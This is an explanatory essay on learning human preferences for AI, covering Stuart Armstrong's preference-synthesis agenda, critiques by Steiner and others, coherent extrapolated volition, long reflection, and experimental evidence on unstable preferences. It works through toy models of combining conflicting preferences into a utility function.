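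Steiner acknowledges other gaps. The test applies only to models that describe a person as an agent with human limits, and he cannot yet define that set. Without the restriction, a sufficiently detailed model would imply that people want to do everything they do. Competence also differs from importance, since someone may be consistent about trivial purchases and muddled about what matters most to them. Competent preferences can also conflict, as when someone wants to eat bacon and stay slim.

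Some of these conflicts arise because people describe themselves at different scales. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he is thinking of a day divided into activities, but when he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds. He is sure he should not give up dancing to sit at home eating sugar, but that judgment is about how to combine the two descriptions and is not part of either. He wants an AI to learn such judgments too.

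This makes the procedure circular, because a learner needs some model of Ruth before it can infer how she wants to be modelled. Steiner accepts the circularity and the resulting dependence on a starting model. This dependence is a real drawback, since a bad enough starting model could lead the learner to misread the objections that should correct that model.

### Where the preferences are

Steiner commented on Armstrong's 2019 agenda that the utility function it aims at, U_H, is located in the AI's model of the person, and that a collection of atoms has no preferences until someone describes it at a coarser level. He argued that once a designer has fixed the learning procedure and the model, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check its answer against, and the task is to model people as they want to be modelled. He added that "humans don't have actual preferences" would be a terrible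 way to introduce the idea to the public.

Armstrong suggested a milder wording, in which people lack actual *consistent* preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. An approximation must approximate something, so this wording implies that there are facts about Ruth's many separate preferences and that a result ignoring most of them would be bad.

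Elsewhere Armstrong goes nearly as far as Steiner. In his post on the preference stance, he writes that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world" but an interpretation. One commenter objected that people can assign numbers to temperatures however they like, even giving hotter things lower numbers, but some things will still be hotter than others. Likewise, the commenter said, anyone who denied that he preferred a happy life to one of pure agony would be factually wrong. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not attribute any specific preferences to people in an objective sense, and that preferences which people can recognize in themselves and one another are enough.

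The commenter has the stronger argument about happiness and agony. It is very hard to believe that an observer who understood what agony feels like could be neutral about whether people want it. The argument is much weaker for Ruth's cigarettes, where both options involve some comfort and some distress. It supports a few constraints that any acceptable model must respect, and allows models to differ on the rest.

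### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists also have reason to doubt that people have fully formed preferences. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when pricing each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet.

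The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), expecting it to disappear when participants had real money at stake. Instead, participants who chose the safer bet priced the other one higher 70% of the time with real money, against 56% without it. A learner that watches choices would therefore often rank the same bets in the opposite order from one that asks for prices.

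The finding from the social security number experiment is less well established. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Nearly all the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so the paper calls the valuations coherent as well as arbitrary.

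Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect among Swedish students in *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability*. But Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The threefold difference in the original study is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much an arbitrary number usually changes the value people put on things.

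In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace what a person chose with what they rejected. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used a card trick to hand participants the rejected face, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) did the same with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They reversed two of each participant's answers on a questionnaire, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

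Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) qualify this result in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* Participants detected 80% of the swaps when an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen, against 33% without that help. This suggests that many people had more of a preference than the basic experiment revealed.

These experiments show that the way people are asked affects the preferences they report, but people may still have preferences before they are asked. A person might have a definite ranking of two bets and misreport it whenever someone asks for a price, in which case the reversal is a bias in the planner. The results count most against a learner that relies on one method of asking.

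### Hard to find, or not there

A commenter on Steiner's opening essay pressed the same point against his five choices. The commenter said the choices show that the right description of a person's values is difficult to infer, but that none of them rules out the existence of a good one. Steiner answered that he was mainly attacking the assumption that people have a utility function that can serve as the standard for judging an AI. The commenter found it confusing that he called the standard picture wrong while arguing that it was too difficult to use, and Steiner agreed that he needed to be clearer about his claim.

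The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes three kinds of incomplete preferences, in which a person neither ranks two options nor regards them as equally good. In the first, there is exactly one way to fill the gap, and the person could discover it through reflection or better information. In the second, there are several ways to fill it, and the outcome is undetermined. In the third, no way to fill it is available, as when someone cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of a friend.

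The commenter's objection succeeds if every gap has one answer. Steiner's list of difficulties does not rule that out, so it does not prove that no true values exist. The example of the mechanical lungs supports his view better. If Ruth has never thought about them, and could come to want or refuse them depending on which arguments she heard first, it is hard to see what fact about her present brain would make one outcome correct, unless one way of describing her is privileged.

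The dispute also affects what an AI should do. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and one rates it at 1,000 out of 10. If one model is true and the AI doesn't know which, it would naturally average them, and the result of 101.8 strongly favors the meal. If all ten are acceptable descriptions of the person, the AI doesn't have to average them and can give more weight to the models that rate the meal low.

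In ordinary cases, reasonable models seem to agree on a great deal. In Steiner's example, dolphin trainers rewarded their animals with fish for each piece of rubbish they brought out of the pool, and the dolphins began tearing the rubbish into smaller pieces. Everyone can see that the trainers wanted a clean pool. Another commenter pointed out that travellers who make an honest effort learn the values of people in foreign countries fairly well. Steiner replied that people who agree on every everyday case can still disagree widely about trolley problems or visions of utopia.

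Ruth shows that disagreement does not require exotic technology, since people already argue over what an addict really wants. Where people do agree, the reason may lie partly in the observers. Armstrong thinks that evolution gave all people an empathy that makes certain interpretations of one another feel natural. He thinks an AI without it could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. In his optimistic scenario, a few added premises would be enough for an AI to interpret people as they interpret each other. In the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples would not separate them. He thinks experiments are needed to find out which scenario is true.

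## Short hypothetical questions or long reflection

Even a learner that interpreted Ruth exactly as her friends do would have to decide which of her preferences to count. It could use the ones she has this week, including the craving, or work out what she would want after years of thought and with better information. Idealization means replacing a person's present preferences with those she would hold after more knowledge or reflection. Armstrong's agenda does very little of this, unlike its main rivals, which rely on it heavily.

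### Partial preferences and their weights

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons in a person's mental model between two situations that differ in only one respect. Ruth has one when she thinks she would rather climb the stairs without wheezing, and another when she thinks lunch would be duller without her colleagues. Each has a weight for how strongly she feels it compared with her other preferences. Armstrong looks inside mental models to get around the theorem about behaviour, and he admits that doing so is itself a normative assumption.

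*Toy model piece #4* gives a formal definition. Let W be the set of all possible worlds, each with its whole history. Let S be some of those worlds, and let ℓ be a one-to-one function from S to W. The partial preference is the claim that

w is better than ℓ(w), for every w in S.

In the stairs example, S contains the worlds in which Ruth climbs easily, and ℓ maps each one to a world that is identical except that Ruth wheezes. For someone who thinks a larger population is better, ℓ removes one person, and applying it repeatedly produces a chain of worlds, each slightly worse than the last. A preference for apples over both bananas and peaches counts as two preferences, because ℓ maps each world to only one other.

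The definition ranks two worlds only if they are on the same chain. A village where Ruth wheezes and a spacefaring civilization where she doesn't are on different chains, so her dislike of wheezing does not rank one above the other. Her partial preferences leave most pairs of worlds unranked, and the method that combines these preferences has to rank the rest.

### What a thought refers to

If Ruth thinks "I wish I were rich", a learner has to find out what "rich" refers to in the world, which is the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes looking for variables inside the brain that predict something outside it. If a pattern of activity is strong when Ruth has money and weak when she has none, that is evidence that the pattern stands for being rich.

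A brain pattern that tracks money will also track things that usually come with it, such as a bigger flat and fewer worries about bills. Armstrong calls concepts that vary together in ordinary experience a web of connotations. He thinks a learner rarely has to single out one of them, because closely correlated concepts lead to nearly the same judgments in ordinary life. A researcher still has to avoid overfitting, because a brain variable defined in a complicated enough way can match almost any outside fact.

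In unfamiliar situations, the connotations in this web stop going together. People who prefer "natural" products often assume that these are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, but a future factory might make healthy, non-polluting food that nobody would call natural. Armstrong suggests following the connotations in such cases, because they carry over to new environments better than the word does. In his interview on AXRP, he said that a concept whose assumptions have failed sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several. Physicists had few real ways to rebuild Newton's concepts after they found that the speed of light is the same however the observer moves. People who care about naturalness seem to have far more ways to redefine it.

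For this reason, Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, however certain the person feels about them. Some of these preferences also rest on mistakes, as when people imagine that reaching a goal will satisfy them permanently. He also gives ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative score, which other considerations can outweigh. He told the Future of Life Institute that he does not object to a hugely transformed future, only to one in which people's moral categories break down, because he thinks a large loss is more likely there than a large gain. An adventurous person might reasonably find this too cautious.

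One commenter on the agenda doubted that grounding could go far enough, because he valued the existence of happy conscious minds but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve this, and said it was a symbol grounding problem. The method is therefore left without an answer to a question that many people care about a great deal.

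### Asking as little as possible

People have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Ruth at her desk is not thinking about her lungs, her politics or her taste in music, but she could answer a question about any of them immediately. Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines these accessible preferences by the short hypothetical events that would bring them to mind, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. The event has to make Ruth use a mental model and reach a judgment in it, but she doesn't have to reply.

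The learner considers all the short events that could happen to a person within a limited period, perhaps a week, and treats each as if it were the first. No question builds on an earlier one, so a clever series of questions cannot steer her answers. The length of the period is a compromise, because a short one gives too much importance to passing urges and a long one allows more drift and manipulation. A questioner who would gain from a particular answer is a separate problem that needs its own remedy.

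A one-step hypothetical introduces an issue the person has never considered, without a long preamble. Armstrong's example is whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Under this method, someone could ask Ruth whether she would take a pill that ended her craving, but could not first give her forty pages of argument about it.

When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make them up, Armstrong said they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to contradict one another depending on wording and timing, but in patterns that a learner can use. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a hypothetical in which someone prices a small violin on many separate occasions. The prices average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the questioner truthfully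 mentions that the violin is handmade. A learner could take the average, or it could decide that one time of day represents the person better or that the response to "handmade" is a passing reaction. The person's meta-preferences would influence those decisions.

In practice, a questioner would get only one or two answers before the questions changed how the person saw the violin. The learner would have to estimate the other prices from how the person values other things, or from a detailed model of the person's brain. The method leaves people undisturbed only because it relies on hypothetical answers.

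Some conditional preferences leave people open to manipulation. "I want to eat something different from what I ate this week" is harmless, but "If I hear a convincing argument that something is good, I want to prefer it" would let a good enough speaker give Ruth almost any preference and then claim that she had agreed to it. Armstrong therefore accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate her could meet its condition. He adds that a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing might cancel itself out, since many different theories can sound convincing. The restriction suits some people badly, because they care more about following an argument to its end than about any of their present opinions, and the method holds them to those opinions anyway.

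### Proposals for thinking longer

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would not think that giving Fred box A helped him, because in an important sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity, whose coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had matured further together.

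The proposed AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky sets no period for the extrapolation, but he describes three ways it can go badly. It may be unpredictable, which he calls spread, or contradict itself, which he calls muddle. It may also end far from the present person, who could find the result incomprehensible. The procedure is only a starting point, because the AI would first work out what procedure people would want, and might replace itself with something else.

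Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which the designer describes a process for working out the right goal instead of writing the goal down. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes Christiano's process as a mathematical model of one human brain, which spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good and then produces a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximize that function, which can be precisely defined even if the AI can only estimate what it is. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it was an adequate solution.

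The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), want real people to do the thinking. In their long reflection, humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then take its time deciding what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible.

| Method | Who does the thinking | What changes | For how long |
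|---|---|---|---|
| One-step hypotheticals | One person as she is now | She considers one new question | Moments, within a period such as a week |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An extrapolated version of humankind | Knowledge, speed of thought, character, life together | No fixed limit |
| Indirect normativity (2012 version) | A model of one brain | Time and unlimited computing power | Centuries |
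| Long reflection | Living people and their descendants | Safety and time for debate | No fixed limit |

Armstrong describes his one-step questions as the first tentative step of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Both ask what a person would think in circumstances that have not arisen, but Yudkowsky's extrapolation takes her further from her present state.

### How thinking longer can go wrong

Armstrong worries that people who think for a very long time may change their values more or less by chance, and stop only when they happen to reach a position they have no inclination to leave. He calls this a random walk to convergence. Reaching such a position does not show that their values have improved.

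In his conversation with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong made a similar point about reflective equilibrium, in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all agree. A mind with very simple preferences, or none, reaches it easily. If many different minds end up in the same equilibrium, he takes that as a sign that the process has discarded much of what made them different. Supporters of reflection usually treat convergence as a sign of success, so evidence of convergence alone will not settle their dispute with Armstrong.

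Ruth's decision about mechanical lungs can show how the order of arguments might matter. Suppose her attitude to the operation runs from 0 (refusing it) to 10 (wanting it), and she starts at 5. One argument is that the lungs, like glasses, are a tool that helps a body do its job, so her attitude should be 9. Another is that if she replaces whatever wears out, she will never have a reason to stop, so her attitude should be 1. Ruth adopts an argument's conclusion if it is within five points of her current view, and otherwise finds the argument unconvincing.

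- **Glasses first:** she moves from 5 to 9. The warning is now eight points away, so she stays at 9.
- **Warning first:** she moves from 5 to 1. The comparison with glasses is now eight points away, so she stays at 1.

In both cases Ruth has heard the same two arguments, and hearing them again doesn't change her view. Each version of her thinks the other was misled. A third argument that concluded 5 would bring both versions back to the middle, but whichever of the original arguments she heard next would move her away from it again. Asking her a short question at the start would have shown that she was undecided, which is true of the actual Ruth.

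All of this depends on her dismissing conclusions far from her own. If she averaged the two conclusions, she would finish at 5 in either order. But a designer who requires her to average has chosen one way of reflecting over another, and that choice needs a justification.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is drawn to the idea that a person's values are the ones an idealized version of them would have, explains why a justification is hard to find. If a robot had a slot that held its goals, engineers could give it more knowledge without changing the slot. He assumes that people have no such slot, so the process that idealizes them also determines what their values turn out to be. Many different processes could be used, and they could produce different values.

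Giving the person full information does not remove the choice. The order in which he learns things may matter, and the result may be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something the present Carlsmith cannot understand. He also imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no false statements, would turn him into an egoist. An idealized self who had read the novel would regard the change as an insight, while one who had not would regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing.

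A person's own attitudes may not identify the right process of reflection either. He may be torn between several processes, or prefer one that locks in his errors. Asking which process his idealized self would choose is circular, because that self depends on the process used to idealize him. Even brainwashing could produce someone who approved of the brainwashing. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* tries to exclude bad influences by allowing more arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". A learner would need to tell hacking from persuasion, which is what the altruist and the egoist disagree about.

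Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. Hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that those would be mistakes. In other cases, he thinks of idealized selves as advisers whose authority he is free to accept or reject.

*Formalizing value extrapolation* records more practical problems that readers of Christiano's proposal raised. The modelled person would have to design his own surroundings, so his early decisions could affect all the later ones. With unlimited computing power, he might also create pleasures that he never left. Christiano expected him to build a pleasant place to work and a community to work with, but agreed that his values could change in other ways. For example, someone who realized he existed only in a hypothetical might change his mind about how much people in hypotheticals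 matter.

### What present preferences get wrong

The two sides agree about mistakes like Fred's about the diamond, because Armstrong's method also corrects or qualifies preferences that depend on false beliefs. They differ on another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. An examination of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky does not count the murder as something Fred wants.

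Armstrong could reach the same answer by giving enough weight to Fred's belief about hatred, a meta-preference Fred already has. If Fred would acquire that belief only after ten more years of growing up, the one-step method would miss it. Armstrong accepts this consequence, and says that if a person is bigoted or selfish, the utility function will be too.

Yudkowsky sees that as a reason to extrapolate further. When he wrote, many people could remember segregated buses, and he suspected that later generations would be appalled by something that now seems normal, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school. A method that records people's current values also records their current prejudices, which is more dangerous if a powerful AI then keeps those values fixed. Armstrong expects human preferences to become stable in the near future, and concedes that his agenda has trouble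 making room for moral growth. He suggests letting values change within defined areas, but thinks this would need careful limits to prevent random change.

Armstrong had said that after one or two questions any further answers would be tainted. A commenter on the violin example questioned this, since people usually trust an opinion more if someone has thought about it for longer. The commenter has a point about opinions people form alone and at leisure, but the objection is weaker when somebody else chooses what they think about.

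Another problem with reflection is that some people do not want it. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* observed that moral views depend heavily on the status games people play, and that some of these games make people want to lock in their views and avoid further thought. If an AI respects this wish, it preserves whatever prejudice lies behind it, but if it overrides the wish, it imposes its designers' opinion that reflection is good for people.

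Yudkowsky suggests a partial compromise in which it is easier for distant future selves to forbid something than to demand it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. He has doubts about building the rule in at the start, because it might make a flawed first version harder to replace. He allows that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different final ones.

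### Whether people converge when they deliberate

Experiments on deliberation last days, not centuries, so they provide only indirect evidence about a long reflection. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Supporters of the two parties moved closer together, compared with a control group. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs talk in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Whether people converged seems to have depended partly on who they talked with, which the designer of a reflection process has to choose.

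In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers, who ought to be good at reflecting. The order and wording of moral puzzles affected the philosophers' judgments as much as those of other academics. Making them wait and consider different versions of a puzzle did not reduce the effects. The experiment collected quick answers to artificial cases and did not show that anyone's values changed permanently. The findings also weaken the case for short questions, because Armstrong's rule that each question must be the first removes the effects of order but not of wording.

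Supporters of long reflection also have doubts about convergence. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people are unlikely to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated by it, even in fairly good conditions. They place more hope in bargains between people with different values. Their argument is philosophical, and no experiment has tested it over anything like the periods it concerns.

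Short questions are easier to study, because researchers can compare a prediction with what the person says. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer questions as that person would. On a standard social survey, the model gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, so the model matched their answers about 85% as often as they did. A model given only demographic details reached about 71% on the same relative measure, so much of the accuracy did not depend on knowing the individual well.

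A larger set of tests by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) was less encouraging. They built simulated "twins" from extensive data about each person and compared them with the real people on 164 outcomes from 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the real ones. Newer models may do better, but these results give little support for having an AI predict a person's answers to thousands of questions she was never asked and treat the predictions as hers.

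Researchers could at least check the predictions in both studies, and the 19% of survey answers that people failed to repeat gives a rough idea of how much of the error comes from the people themselves. They can ask Ruth today whether she would take the pill and check a model's prediction against her answer, but they cannot ask her what she would say after a century of thought.

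## Combining conflicting preferences into one utility function

Ruth's answers to short questions will conflict. After lunch she would rather smoke, and climbing the stairs she would rather have clear lungs. Preference synthesis is Armstrong's procedure for turning such answers into one utility function, U_H, for one person H at roughly one moment. U_H scores whole worlds, including their histories, because people care about things like not speaking ill of the dead. Armstrong wants a utility function mainly because he expects it to stay stable in a system that can modify itself. His 2019 agenda describes the procedure in words, and two posts from later that year add a formula and a worked example.

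### From separate wishes to full preferences

The learner starts by grouping similar partial preferences. Ruth dislikes wheezing on the stairs, coughing at night and running out of breath when she chases a bus, which probably belong together as a preference about her lungs. Armstrong expects ordinary machine learning to do most of this grouping, since many algorithms already sort data by similarity. Meta-preferences can help too. If Ruth strongly wants to be free of bias, the learner can use her idea of bias to decide which of her preferences to group as biases.

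The learner then extends each group until it compares all possible worlds, but only on the subject of the original preferences. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to pain, violence and theft in any world, but it would still have no bearing on music. Without this step, a utility function could be consistent with everything Ruth has ever thought and give no guidance about anything else.

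Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, objected to this step in a comment because he could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a happy mind. He called this a very hard philosophical problem, and suggested that researchers first work out what people do when they do philosophy and then teach it to an AI. Until someone solves the problem, nobody will know how to define the most important term in the U_H of a person who cares about happy minds above all else.

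Each preference also needs a weight. Armstrong would like to take the weights from the trade-offs people make in their own mental models. A commenter on the worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), saw a problem with any weights that come from answers to questions, because people find it hard to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and they may not notice their mistakes. The commenter wanted a model of the person that could learn about this failing from other kinds of evidence.

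Armstrong thinks preferences rarely conflict so completely that no compromise exists. For example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games. He expects that adding preferences together with the right weights will produce compromises like this.

### The combining rule

Armstrong's first idea was to add half of each comparison's weight to the preferred option's score and subtract half from the other option's score. *Toy model piece #5* (2019) explains why he dropped it. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, all with weight 1. A wins two comparisons and scores 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1, even though the person prefers A to B. If they also preferred B to some option F, B would score higher than A.

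The replacement treats each weight as a distance. If a preference with weight w ranks H above G, and no other preference mentions either of them, U(H) − U(G) should equal w. When preferences conflict, no function can get every distance right, so the learner chooses the U that minimizes

the sum over all preferences of w × (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])².

Armstrong calls this sum the energy of U. If one preference covers many pairs of worlds, its contribution is the average of its squared gaps multiplied by its weight.

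Suppose the only preferences are A over B, B over C and A over C, each with weight 1. The first two imply that A is 2 above C, and the third implies that it is 1 above. By symmetry, A is the same distance x above B as B is above C. The learner minimizes 2(1 − x)² + (1 − 2x)², which gives x = 2/3. A ends up 4/3 above C, between the two implied distances. Adding D, E or F below B no longer affects how A compares with B.

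Under the new rule, a third option can still reverse a direct comparison. In an invented example, Ruth prefers a cigarette to nicotine gum with weight 1, gum to a nicotine patch with weight 5, and a cigarette to a patch with weight 1. The first two answers put the cigarette 6 above the patch, but the third puts it only 1 above. The rule resolves this conflict by placing gum 1.27 above the cigarette, even though Ruth said she preferred the cigarette. If nobody had asked her about patches, the rule would have placed the cigarette 1 above the gum. No utility function can match all three answers, but it is odd that the ranking of the other two options depends on the one she likes least.

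Companies that train language models on human comparisons also have to combine conflicting preferences, usually without having chosen a rule for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard method implicitly uses Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The conflicts may come from raters with different tastes, one rater's inconsistency, or raters applying different criteria.

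The choice of estimator affects the result. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) tested a modified method on a panel of simulated people and found 8% disagreement with the group's true preferences, compared with 12% for the standard method. This comparison was possible only because the simulation's designers specified those preferences, which nobody can do for Ruth.

### A robot that sorts cubes and eggs

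Armstrong's worked example uses an imaginary robot, which he describes as sloppily trained, in place of a person. Red cubes and blue eggs arrive on a conveyor belt, and the robot can carry them to bins or leave them on the floor. Anything that reaches the right-hand end of the belt leaves the room for good. The robot has many small internal models instead of one consistent goal, and its answers vary with the wording of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation.

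Its main preferences about a red cube are:

- the cube bin is better than the egg bin (weight 20);
- the cube bin is better than the floor (weight 12);
- the floor is better than the egg bin (weight 12).

These preferences conflict slightly, because the first implies a difference of 20 between the bins and the last two together imply 24. If the floor is worth 0, the cube bin a and the egg bin −a, the learner minimizes 20(20 − 2a)² + 24(12 − a)², which gives a = 544/52, or about 10.46. That lies between 10, which the first preference alone implies, and 12, which the other two imply.

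The robot cares less about eggs, so Armstrong subtracts 3 from each weight, leaving 17, 9 and 9. The same calculation gives 370/43, or about 8.60, for an egg in the right bin. The robot also prefers some floor squares to others, but with a weight of only 0.001. Armstrong assumes a learning algorithm would discard this preference as noise.

Armstrong multiplies each squared gap by w because he thinks that when people only slightly prefer one thing to another, they also don't mind much if the ranking comes out the other way. He accepts that in other agents, the size of a preference might not match its importance. A designer who disagreed with him about people could drop the w and minimize the plain squared gaps. Armstrong does not calculate the result, but with his weights, a cube's value would then be 32/3 (10.67) and an egg's 26/3 (8.67).

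Suppose the robot has time to bin either 9 cubes or 11 eggs.

| Rule | Value per cube | Value per egg | 9 cubes | 11 eggs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's weighted squares | 10.46 | 8.60 | 94.2 | 94.7 | Eggs |
| Plain squares | 10.67 | 8.67 | 96.0 | 95.3 | Cubes |

Both rules use the same answers from the same robot, and those answers don't favour either rule. But the rules recommend different things only when the robot can trade one cube for between about 1.216 and 1.231 eggs.

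### When preferences do not connect

The conveyor belt is harder to handle. The robot prefers a cube on the floor to one on the belt (weight 2) and dislikes any object moving one square to the right (weight 1). The first preference links the belt to the rest of the room, so the formula can put both on one scale. A cube leaving the room lowers the robot's utility by 4.44.

For eggs, subtracting 3 from a weight of 2 gives a negative number, which Armstrong sets to zero, so the robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. No chain of comparisons then connects the belt to the floor. The formula fixes the differences in utility within each group of connected situations, but not between groups. Armstrong's default gives every group the same average utility, which is 0 here.

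For eggs, the belt's four squares and the exit form one group. From left to right, the squares get values of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and an egg that leaves the room gets −2. Armstrong says common sense would give 0, −1, −2 and −3, and −4 for leaving, so his default halves the penalty for losing an egg. It also makes the first square worth 2 more than the floor, so a robot with an egg left over at the end of its shift and no time to reach a bin would do best to put the egg back on the belt, though none of its preferences support doing that.

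A reader of an earlier post in the series gave a human version of this problem. Someone thinks that more social connection is better when everyone has food, water and shelter, and that in extreme poverty it is better to live in a country with a good safety net. The first preference compares good worlds and the second compares bad ones, so if both groups have the same average utility, a typical good world is worth no more than a typical bad one. When a reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong replied that there was currently no information to distinguish the groups.

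That answer is reasonable for the robot but not for people, who would readily say that plenty is better than poverty. A learner can ask them, and one answer is enough to connect the groups. The default causes problems when nobody thinks to ask or the person has no answer.

### Meta-preferences change the weights

Ruth's wish to be rid of her craving is a meta-preference, and the procedure has to give it some weight. Armstrong first combines a person's meta-preferences by the same method as ordinary preferences, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights on the ordinary ones. A meta-preference does not override an ordinary preference just because it is at a higher level. He writes that a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

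In the robot example, a meta-preference changes another preference's weight by an amount equal to its own weight. If the same arithmetic applied to Ruth, with a weight of 3 on her craving and 2 on her health, a wish of weight 0.5 to lose the craving would reduce the craving's weight to 2.5, and she would still smoke. A wish of weight 1.5 would reduce it to 1.5, and abstaining would score higher under U_H.

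The robot has a meta-preference, with weight 1, that its preferences about cubes and eggs should mirror each other. This subtracts 1 from each weight for cubes and adds 1 to each weight for eggs. The weights become 19, 11 and 11 for cubes and 18, 10 and 10 for eggs, which gives values of about 9.84 and 9.22. A meta-preference weight of 1.5 would have made the two values equal. Eleven eggs are now worth more than 9 cubes, about 101 to 89, and using plain squares gives the same result. The choice previously depended on the designer's formula, but the robot's meta-preference has settled it.

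Another meta-preference, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The two preferences about the belt have weights of 2 and 1, so it reduces both to zero, and the strange egg values disappear. A weight of 2 is enough, even though losing a cube lowered utility by 4.44, because a meta-preference changes the weights that go into the formula, not the values that come out.

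Steiner doubts that people's meta-preferences deserve this much influence. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he writes that people often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. He criticizes Armstrong's design for relying on such statements. Its learner collects many separate answers, each from a person who has not heard the other questions, and then has to use further answers of the same kind to make them consistent. Steiner would rather have the AI build one explicit model of the person to provide that consistency. He also thinks the agenda has too many hand-designed parts, citing Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*.

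A commenter on Armstrong's post *A theory of human values* worried that schemes like this one would lock in people's values before anyone understood how philosophy makes progress. The commenter would have been less concerned if the scheme were applied to someone like William MacAskill. Most people's meta-preferences have had much less scrutiny than a moral philosopher's, but the procedure gives both the same authority.

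### Preferences about the method

Some people have views about how to combine preferences. A philosopher may want higher-level or simple preferences to count for more. Armstrong lets such views change the method if they concern how the learner constructs U_H, the combined utility function. A person can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, but can't require U_H itself to be simple, because that is a demand about the result.

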